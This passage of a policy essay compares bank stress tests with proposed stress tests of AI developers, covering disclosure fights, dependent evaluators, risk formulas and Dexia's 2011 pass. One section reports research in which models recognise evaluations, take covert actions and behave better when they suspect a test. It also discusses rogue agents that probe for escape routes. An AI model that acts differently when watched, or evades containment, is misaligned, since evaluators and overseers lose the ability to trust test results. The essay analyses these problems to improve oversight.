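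In an April 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters asked the Federal Reserve to withdraw the proposals. They wrote that the Federal Reserve was letting banks choose the questions and then giving them the "answer key". Much of their evidence came from the Federal Reserve itself, which had argued in its defence against the lawsuit that full disclosure would let banks change their results without materially changing their risks. It had also warned of a "model monoculture", in which every bank copies the official models and misses the same dangers. Warren and Waters also cited the test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing, for which the law had required the regulator to publish its models.

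The two sides also disagreed about the revised models. The Federal Reserve estimated that they would reduce required capital by about 2.2%. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models alone would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. A new model of banks' income offset much of this, but he doubted the offset would last, because it relied partly on the industry's own estimates.

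The 2026 test is weak evidence of a ratchet. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Federal Reserve reduced the assumed shocks to some mortgage securities and commodities after the comments. Ranganathan (2026), in *Bank stress test, rest in peace*, adds that ten-year interest rates fell only to 2.3% in the scenario, compared with 1% the year before, which raised banks' projected income. The overall fall in capital was the smallest since 2020. But one round is not enough to tell whether the comments or something else made the test milder.

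Consultation has also slowed the process, as critics predicted. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr objected that freezing capital buffers until 2027, to allow time for comments on the models, left requirements at outdated levels.

The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6-1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr dissenting again. The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two results. It expects yearly swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half and total requirements to stay roughly the same.

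One of the changes should make gaming the test harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and only the worse result will count. A bank that has protected itself against one shock may lose heavily in the other.

Barr's own solution was to stop using the results to set capital requirements and to raise ordinary requirements to compensate. The Federal Reserve would then have no legal reason to consult on its scenarios. An AI regulator would face the same choice. A developer has a strong claim to see the rules beforehand if a failed test can keep its model off the market, but secrecy is much easier to defend if supervisors use the results only to decide where to look.

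### Examiners who depend on the company

Firms can also put pressure on whoever grades them, as banks could with the credit rating agencies they paid before 2008. A few large banks created most mortgage-backed securities, so an agency that lost one of these customers lost much of its business. The agencies also helped design some of the securities they later rated, so a good rating was almost guaranteed. American regulations made the ratings matter more, because some institutions could hold only securities that approved agencies considered safe.

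A company that evaluates AI models could end up in a similar position. There are even fewer frontier developers than there were large issuers of mortgage securities, and an evaluator that depends on one of them for half its income would find it hard to deliver bad news. An evaluator might also advise a developer on its safeguards and later grade them. Regulators eventually barred rating agencies from rating products they had helped to design, and the same rule would suit AI auditors. The White House accord allows this problem to arise because it does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government.

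### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may act differently in a test because tests often look artificial, whereas a bank's loans do not change when an examiner looks at them. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since the model might have learned in training that situations resembling a test call for careful behaviour.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from evaluations or real use. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real example, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

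The researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so the result doesn't show that a model would consider the question unprompted, or that it would act differently if it did.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from its user. Across 26 evaluations unlike its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that suspecting a test made it behave better. They could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

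Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model said it might be in a test during about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model behaved worse in some tests. The 13% counts only what the model wrote, so it may have recognised more tests.

All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would have developers block a training run if a model recognises tests too often, which suggests that the problem persists.

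A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

misbehaviour in tests = (1 − share of tests recognised) × misbehaviour in real use

If evaluators see misbehaviour in one test in 1,000, the rate in real use could be much higher:

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|
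| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10% |

Evaluators rarely know which row applies to them. They could not find out just by training a model to stop mentioning tests, because the model might still recognise tests.

A stress test of the company is less vulnerable to this, because the scenario assumes that the model has misbehaved. But the regulator still needs evaluations to choose a plausible scenario, and if models seem less capable or better behaved in those evaluations than they are in real use, the scenario will be too mild. A safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour in tests has the same weakness.

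A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the evaluation accidents of 2026, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but the organisations they reached were real.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Revealing the scenario late** makes it harder to prepare for. To discourage window dressing, the Federal Reserve has told banks the start date of its market shock only when it announces the scenarios. The proposed new timetable would still offer some protection, because the test would use banks' balance sheets as of 30 September, about two weeks before the deadline for publishing the proposed scenarios. An AI regulator could similarly collect staffing records and system settings before it reveals the scenario.

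If the scenario is secret until the test begins, the developer cannot object beforehand that it is impossible, and an official with a grudge could exploit that. The regulator could let a judge or another outsider with security clearance check the scenario in advance, and publish it once it is no longer in use. A test of a hosted model also does not stay secret for long, because the testers' requests pass through the developer's computers. The developer would have to promise not to study the requests or train on them, and somebody would have to check that it kept the promise.

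**Unannounced tests** would keep companies from stationing contractors by the phones just for the test, and would avoid the advance notice that critics fault in mock attacks on nuclear plants. They would be unfair mainly because of luck, since one company may be tested on a quiet evening and another during a real outage. Repeating the test would help. Suppose a well-prepared company responds properly 90% of the time and a badly prepared one 30% of the time. If a company must succeed in at least two out of three tests, the good company's chance of failing falls from 10% to about 3%, and the bad company's chance of passing falls from 30% to about 22%. But three tests would disrupt three nights instead of one, which would be a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one.

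**Independent testers** would face less of the pressure that the rating agencies faced, especially if the regulator assigned them and paid them from a common fund. Developers would no longer choose who gets access to their systems. They could reasonably refuse a tester who also works for a competitor, so the regulator would need a quick procedure for such objections. If it let companies reject testers without giving reasons, they would soon be choosing their own again. Independence would not stop a model from recognising a test. To address that, testers would need more realistic tests, and regulators would also have to look at records of real use, which raises questions about customers' privacy.

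**Public principles with private details** would mean consulting on the general kinds of emergency, the pass line and the method of measurement, while keeping the date, the starting point and the sequence of events secret. A developer would know, for example, that it had to stop rogue agents within 25 minutes at any hour, but not whether they would start in a customer's account or in its own test environment. This seems the best compromise for a test with serious consequences. It might not prevent lawsuits, since banks sued the Federal Reserve even though it had followed a version of this approach for years.

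An appeal would have to be quick to be useful to a developer. If a failed test delays a model's release, the company could lose its lead during a three-month review, even if it wins the appeal. The regulator could give an independent panel a week to decide, with access to the secret scenario and the timings, and meanwhile let the developer run the model on a smaller scale if the fault allows it.

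## Does passing a scenario say anything about how likely a catastrophe is?

Suppose the regulator solves all of these problems, so that its scenario is up to date, its testers are independent, and the developer passes honestly. The result still provides only a small part of the support needed to conclude, as many people will, that the developer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe depends on many numbers, and a test of one scenario gives information about just one of them.

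### What a pass changes

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that a risk analysis has to establish what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A stress test does not estimate how likely its scenario is.

A full analysis would answer all three questions for every scenario. Critics of a US government study of reactor accidents objected that nobody can list every scenario, and that the missing ones worried them most. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was a valid point and proposed adding a category called "other", with its own probability. Garrick later wrote that incompleteness is the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

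For a stress test, "other" means everything the regulator did not test. With that category added, the earlier sum over possible events becomes

total risk = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pᵤfᵤ

Here p is the yearly chance of an event, f is the company's chance of failing if that event happens, and u stands for everything untested. The categories must not overlap, or the same event would count twice. Passing a scenario is evidence about f for that one event.

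An invented example with a single tested scenario shows how much this matters.

| | Chance of the event in a year | Chance of failure if it happens | Risk in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested scenario | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Everything untested | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Total | | | 1.3% |

The company then practises, repairs its shutdown system and cuts its failure rate in the tested scenario from 50% to 5%. The risk from that scenario falls to 0.05% and the total falls to 0.85%, so a tenfold improvement on the test reduces the total risk by about a third. If the company never failed the tested scenario, its total risk would still be 0.8%.

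Reusing the same scenario next year would achieve very little, since at most 0.05 percentage points of risk are left to remove. The regulator would do better to test something from the second row.

Some repairs also help with events that nobody tested. If the company hired engineers to work through the night, its failure rate in untested events might fall from 40% to 30%, which would bring the total to 0.65%. But if it moved those engineers from other security work, the rate for untested events might rise. If it rose to 62.5%, the total would return to its original 1.3%, even though the test result would be much better.

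The formula also treats all failures as equally bad. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a likely small accident with an unlikely huge one. A 1% annual chance of ten deaths and a one in 100,000 annual chance of 10,000 deaths both average 0.1 deaths a year, but few governments would treat them alike. They would instead show the chance of at least ten deaths, at least 100, and so on. A regulator could likewise apply the formula separately to each size of disaster. The tested scenario might account for most of the risk of a moderate disaster but hardly any of the risk of the worst.

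### Attackers who try another way in

A recession does not become less likely because banks have prepared for it. A thief, however, may avoid a defence that he knows is strong. In the example, the chance of the tested event was 1% a year. Suppose that this event is an attack, and that after the repairs half of the attackers switch to routes that the regulator did not test. The tested event now has a chance of 0.5% and the untested ones 2.5%:

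0.5% × 5% + 2.5% × 40% = 1.025%

The total is about 1.03%, so the switch cancels nearly two-fifths of the improvement. If all of them switched, the total would be 1.2%, still lower than the original 1.3%, because the untested routes were harder for attackers than the tested one had been.

Repairs don't guarantee a lower risk. If attackers succeeded 60% of the time on untested routes, the risk before the repairs would have been 1.7%. It would rise to 1.8% if every attacker switched to those routes, because the repaired route had worked only half the time.

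Some attackers might give up instead. In the original example, if half of them did, the total would fall to about 0.83%. A regulator can't easily tell which of these has happened, because it sees only detected attacks. Publishing the results probably encourages switching, since attackers can learn from them which routes to avoid.

Unlike an accident, a rogue AI agent that cannot get out through one gap may look for another, so a developer should not assume that closing the gap in the scenario removes the danger.

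### How many passes are enough?

The example assumed that the company's new failure rate was 5%. A regulator would have to estimate it from a small number of tests.

Suppose the company passes 20 tests in a row. If its true failure rate were 14%, the chance of this would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

or one in 20. Statisticians would say that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 14%. At a higher rate, such a good run would be even less likely. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of tests.

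| Passes in a row, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Doctors face the same problem when a surgeon reports a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule that for more than 30 operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the death rate is about three divided by the number of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could therefore still have a death rate of 1%.

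To support the 5% in the example, the developer would need 59 passes in a row, or about five tests a month for a year. With only 20 passes, the tested scenario could still contribute 0.14%, which would bring the total to 0.94%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the real event. Twenty tests in one month with the same engineer on duty might provide little more evidence than one. If the tests are spread over two years, the developer will have replaced its models several times, and the early passes will be out of date.

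Combining results from several companies gives a larger sample, but the resulting failure rate describes the group rather than any one company. The NRC's record of roughly 400 mock attacks is long enough to estimate how often American nuclear plants lost these exercises, but it doesn't show which plants would lose the next one.

### Dexia's pass in 2011

For the EU-wide bank test of July 2011, the European Central Bank wrote a two-year adverse scenario, and a bank needed core capital of at least 5% of its risk-weighted assets to pass. Under that scenario, the ratio at Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local authorities, fell from 12.1% to 10.4%, according to the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011). Dexia's 10.4% was more than twice the pass mark and well above the 7.7% for all the tested banks together.

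By October Dexia needed a rescue. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014) explains why. Dexia relied on investors to keep lending to it, and they were losing confidence in banks that had lent heavily to indebted governments. Interest rates fell sharply that summer, so Dexia had to hand over billions of euros in extra collateral on its interest-rate contracts. Many of its bonds also came due when they were hard to replace. Dexia announced a loss of almost €4 billion for the second quarter, and on 3 October the rating agency Moody's downgraded its Belgian bank. Customers withdrew several hundred million euros within a week.

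The Belgian government bought the Belgian bank for €4 billion that month. In December the Commission approved a temporary guarantee from France, Belgium and Luxembourg for €45 billion of the remaining group's borrowing (Agence Europe, *Guarantees approved for Dexia temporarily*, 2011).

The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia was running out of cash. The scenario covered some of the relevant risks. It made borrowing more expensive and required banks to set money aside for losses on government bonds, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). But it left out a government default, as City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* points out. Passing also did not depend on whether a bank could keep borrowing, so Dexia's crisis fell mostly under the formula's untested term.

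Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports the Commission's argument that government debt markets had worsened since July. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for banking rules, said the problem was now more a shortage of cash than of capital. Both explanations are reasonable, but they imply that the real crisis differed from the scenario. They also don't account for some of the losses. The test used balance sheets from December 2010, although the second quarter of 2011 had ended two weeks before the results came out.

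VoxEU, an economic policy website, published a stronger defence. The regulators had released details of each bank's funding along with its result, and these showed that many European banks, including Dexia, depended too much on borrowing from investors. Anyone who read the details could have learned more about Dexia's weakness than from its capital ratio.

Dexia was one of 82 banks that passed, so its rescue does not show that passing was worthless. But the previous year's test was also misleading about two Irish banks, which the Reserve Bank of Australia notes passed and later needed a lot more capital, mostly from the Irish government. Dexia's capital ratio was a poor guide to whether it would run out of cash, and an AI developer's containment time is a poor guide to whether its weights are safe from theft. A developer could therefore show that it can stop rogue agents in 15 minutes and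 still have its weights stolen.

### The case for testing without probabilities

Defenders of stress tests can accept all this and still think the tests are worthwhile, because a failure is informative even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. A developer that takes three hours to stop its agents should fix its shutdown system whether the chance of the attack is one in 20 or one in 500.

A regulator also learns more from one failure than from one pass. If the company's failure rate were below 5%, it would fail a single test less than one time in 20, so a failure is good evidence that the rate is higher than that. A 5% rate is already worrying for a disaster on the scale of the hospital attack. By the same reasoning, a single pass is good evidence only that the rate is below 95%.

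A failure may also reveal a fault in the rules. Turk (2020), in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies*, asks who has failed when a bank obeys every regulation and still does badly. He thinks regulators should use stress tests to find weaknesses in their own requirements. If three developers that followed every rule all failed the hospital scenario, a regulator should probably change the rules and also ask for repairs.

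Comparing developers doesn't require a probability either, at least within one scenario. If one developer fails half the time and another fails 5% of the time, the first is ten times as risky in that scenario, whether the scenario has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of happening. This assumes both are equally likely to face it, which may be wrong if one runs far more agents. The Systemic Risk Centre considers comparison the one advantage bank supervisors have over banks, which know more about their own business.

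Stress tests can also make companies safer against events outside the scenario. The Systemic Risk Centre regards stress tests as the main reason that American banks hold so much more capital than before the financial crisis. Capital absorbs losses from any source, so a bank that raised more because of a recession scenario was also better protected against fraud or a war. Repairs at an AI developer are often more specific. For example, blocking one method of getting round a model's refusals does not protect the developer against theft.

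Defenders can also argue that the missing probabilities would be guesses. Researchers who study AI risk largely agree that these probabilities are hard to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that scenarios have become more sophisticated but that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance in which harmful events occur at random, at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. Without past claims, people using the model have to guess the rate and the size of the losses, and *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the possible routes to an AI catastrophe are hard to anticipate.

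Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a measure of how confident someone is. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a number from 1 to 10 out of a basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick think that people with too little data have no alternative to probability in this sense.

Their argument shows that a regulator could always write down its beliefs, though these might be too vague to be very useful. Suppose its experts put the chance of an untested event between 0.5% and 8% a year. After the repairs in the example, the total risk would be between 0.25% and 3.25%, a thirteenfold range. A regulator could hardly fine a company on that basis. But cutting the failure rate in the tested scenario from 50% to 5% would be an improvement anywhere in the range, unless it made the untested dangers worse.

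### The likelihood hidden in the scenario

The strongest reply to the defenders is that a regulator cannot choose a scenario without some view of how likely it is. The phrase "severe but plausible" already implies one. A regulator that claimed to know nothing about likelihood could not explain why it tested an attack on 20 hospitals instead of 2,000, or why it tested for rogue agents at all.

Leaving this judgement unstated makes it easier for the regulator to choose a mild scenario. The Reserve Bank of Australia observes that regulators who publish each bank's results generally choose more likely scenarios than those who keep them secret, so a pass in a published test may mean less. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the scenario in the 2018 test was not severe enough for every country. The simulated shocks were milder than those of the 2008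 crisis, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points out shortcomings in latest EBA stress test*. Banks that passed had therefore not shown that they could survive a repeat of that crisis.

A regulator also needs rough likelihoods to decide what to test next. The 2023 American bank stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession, while central banks were raising them quickly to fight inflation. The Systemic Risk Centre thinks a second scenario with inflation would have been particularly useful that year, and recommends three to five scenarios in each test. Each additional scenario covers some previously untested events, but even five would leave most possible events untested.

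*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply whatever the probabilities are. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a rough range for the likelihood of its scenario, with its reasons, and judging companies only on how they respond to it.

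Critics also worry that people will treat a pass as proof of safety. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) warned that the scenario was not a forecast, but also said the test's assumptions were intended to restore confidence in the banks. It is hard to do both, since a reader who takes the warning seriously has less reason to feel confident. Supervisors can also mislead themselves. Tarullo quotes a 2019 speech in which Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that tests that did not evolve risked "breeding complacency from both supervisors and banks".

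### What a regulator could say after a pass

Some statements about a developer follow from a pass, others need more evidence, and the most reassuring one doesn't follow at all.

| Statement | Does a pass support it? |
|---|---|
| The developer stopped the test agents in 22 minutes. | Yes, this is the result itself. |
| It would probably contain a similar attack. | Yes, if it has passed several unannounced tests and its models and systems have changed little since. |
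| It is better prepared for this attack than a rival. | Yes, if both faced the same scenario and luck cannot explain the difference. |
| It is less likely to cause a catastrophe than last year. | Only with evidence about its other defences, how attackers have responded and what its new models can do. |
| It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. | No. |

To support the last statement, the regulator would need an estimate for every term in the formula. Providers under the EU Code already estimate some of these terms for their own scenarios. The regulator could replace a provider's guess about its own response with the test result, but the estimate of the untested term would still depend on judgement.

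The regulator could reduce misreading by publishing, with each result, the number of tests behind it and the main dangers left untested. Broad categories such as "theft by an employee" would be enough and would give an attacker little help. In July 2011, a similar note beside Dexia's 10.4% result could have stated that the pass line did not cover a loss of funding.
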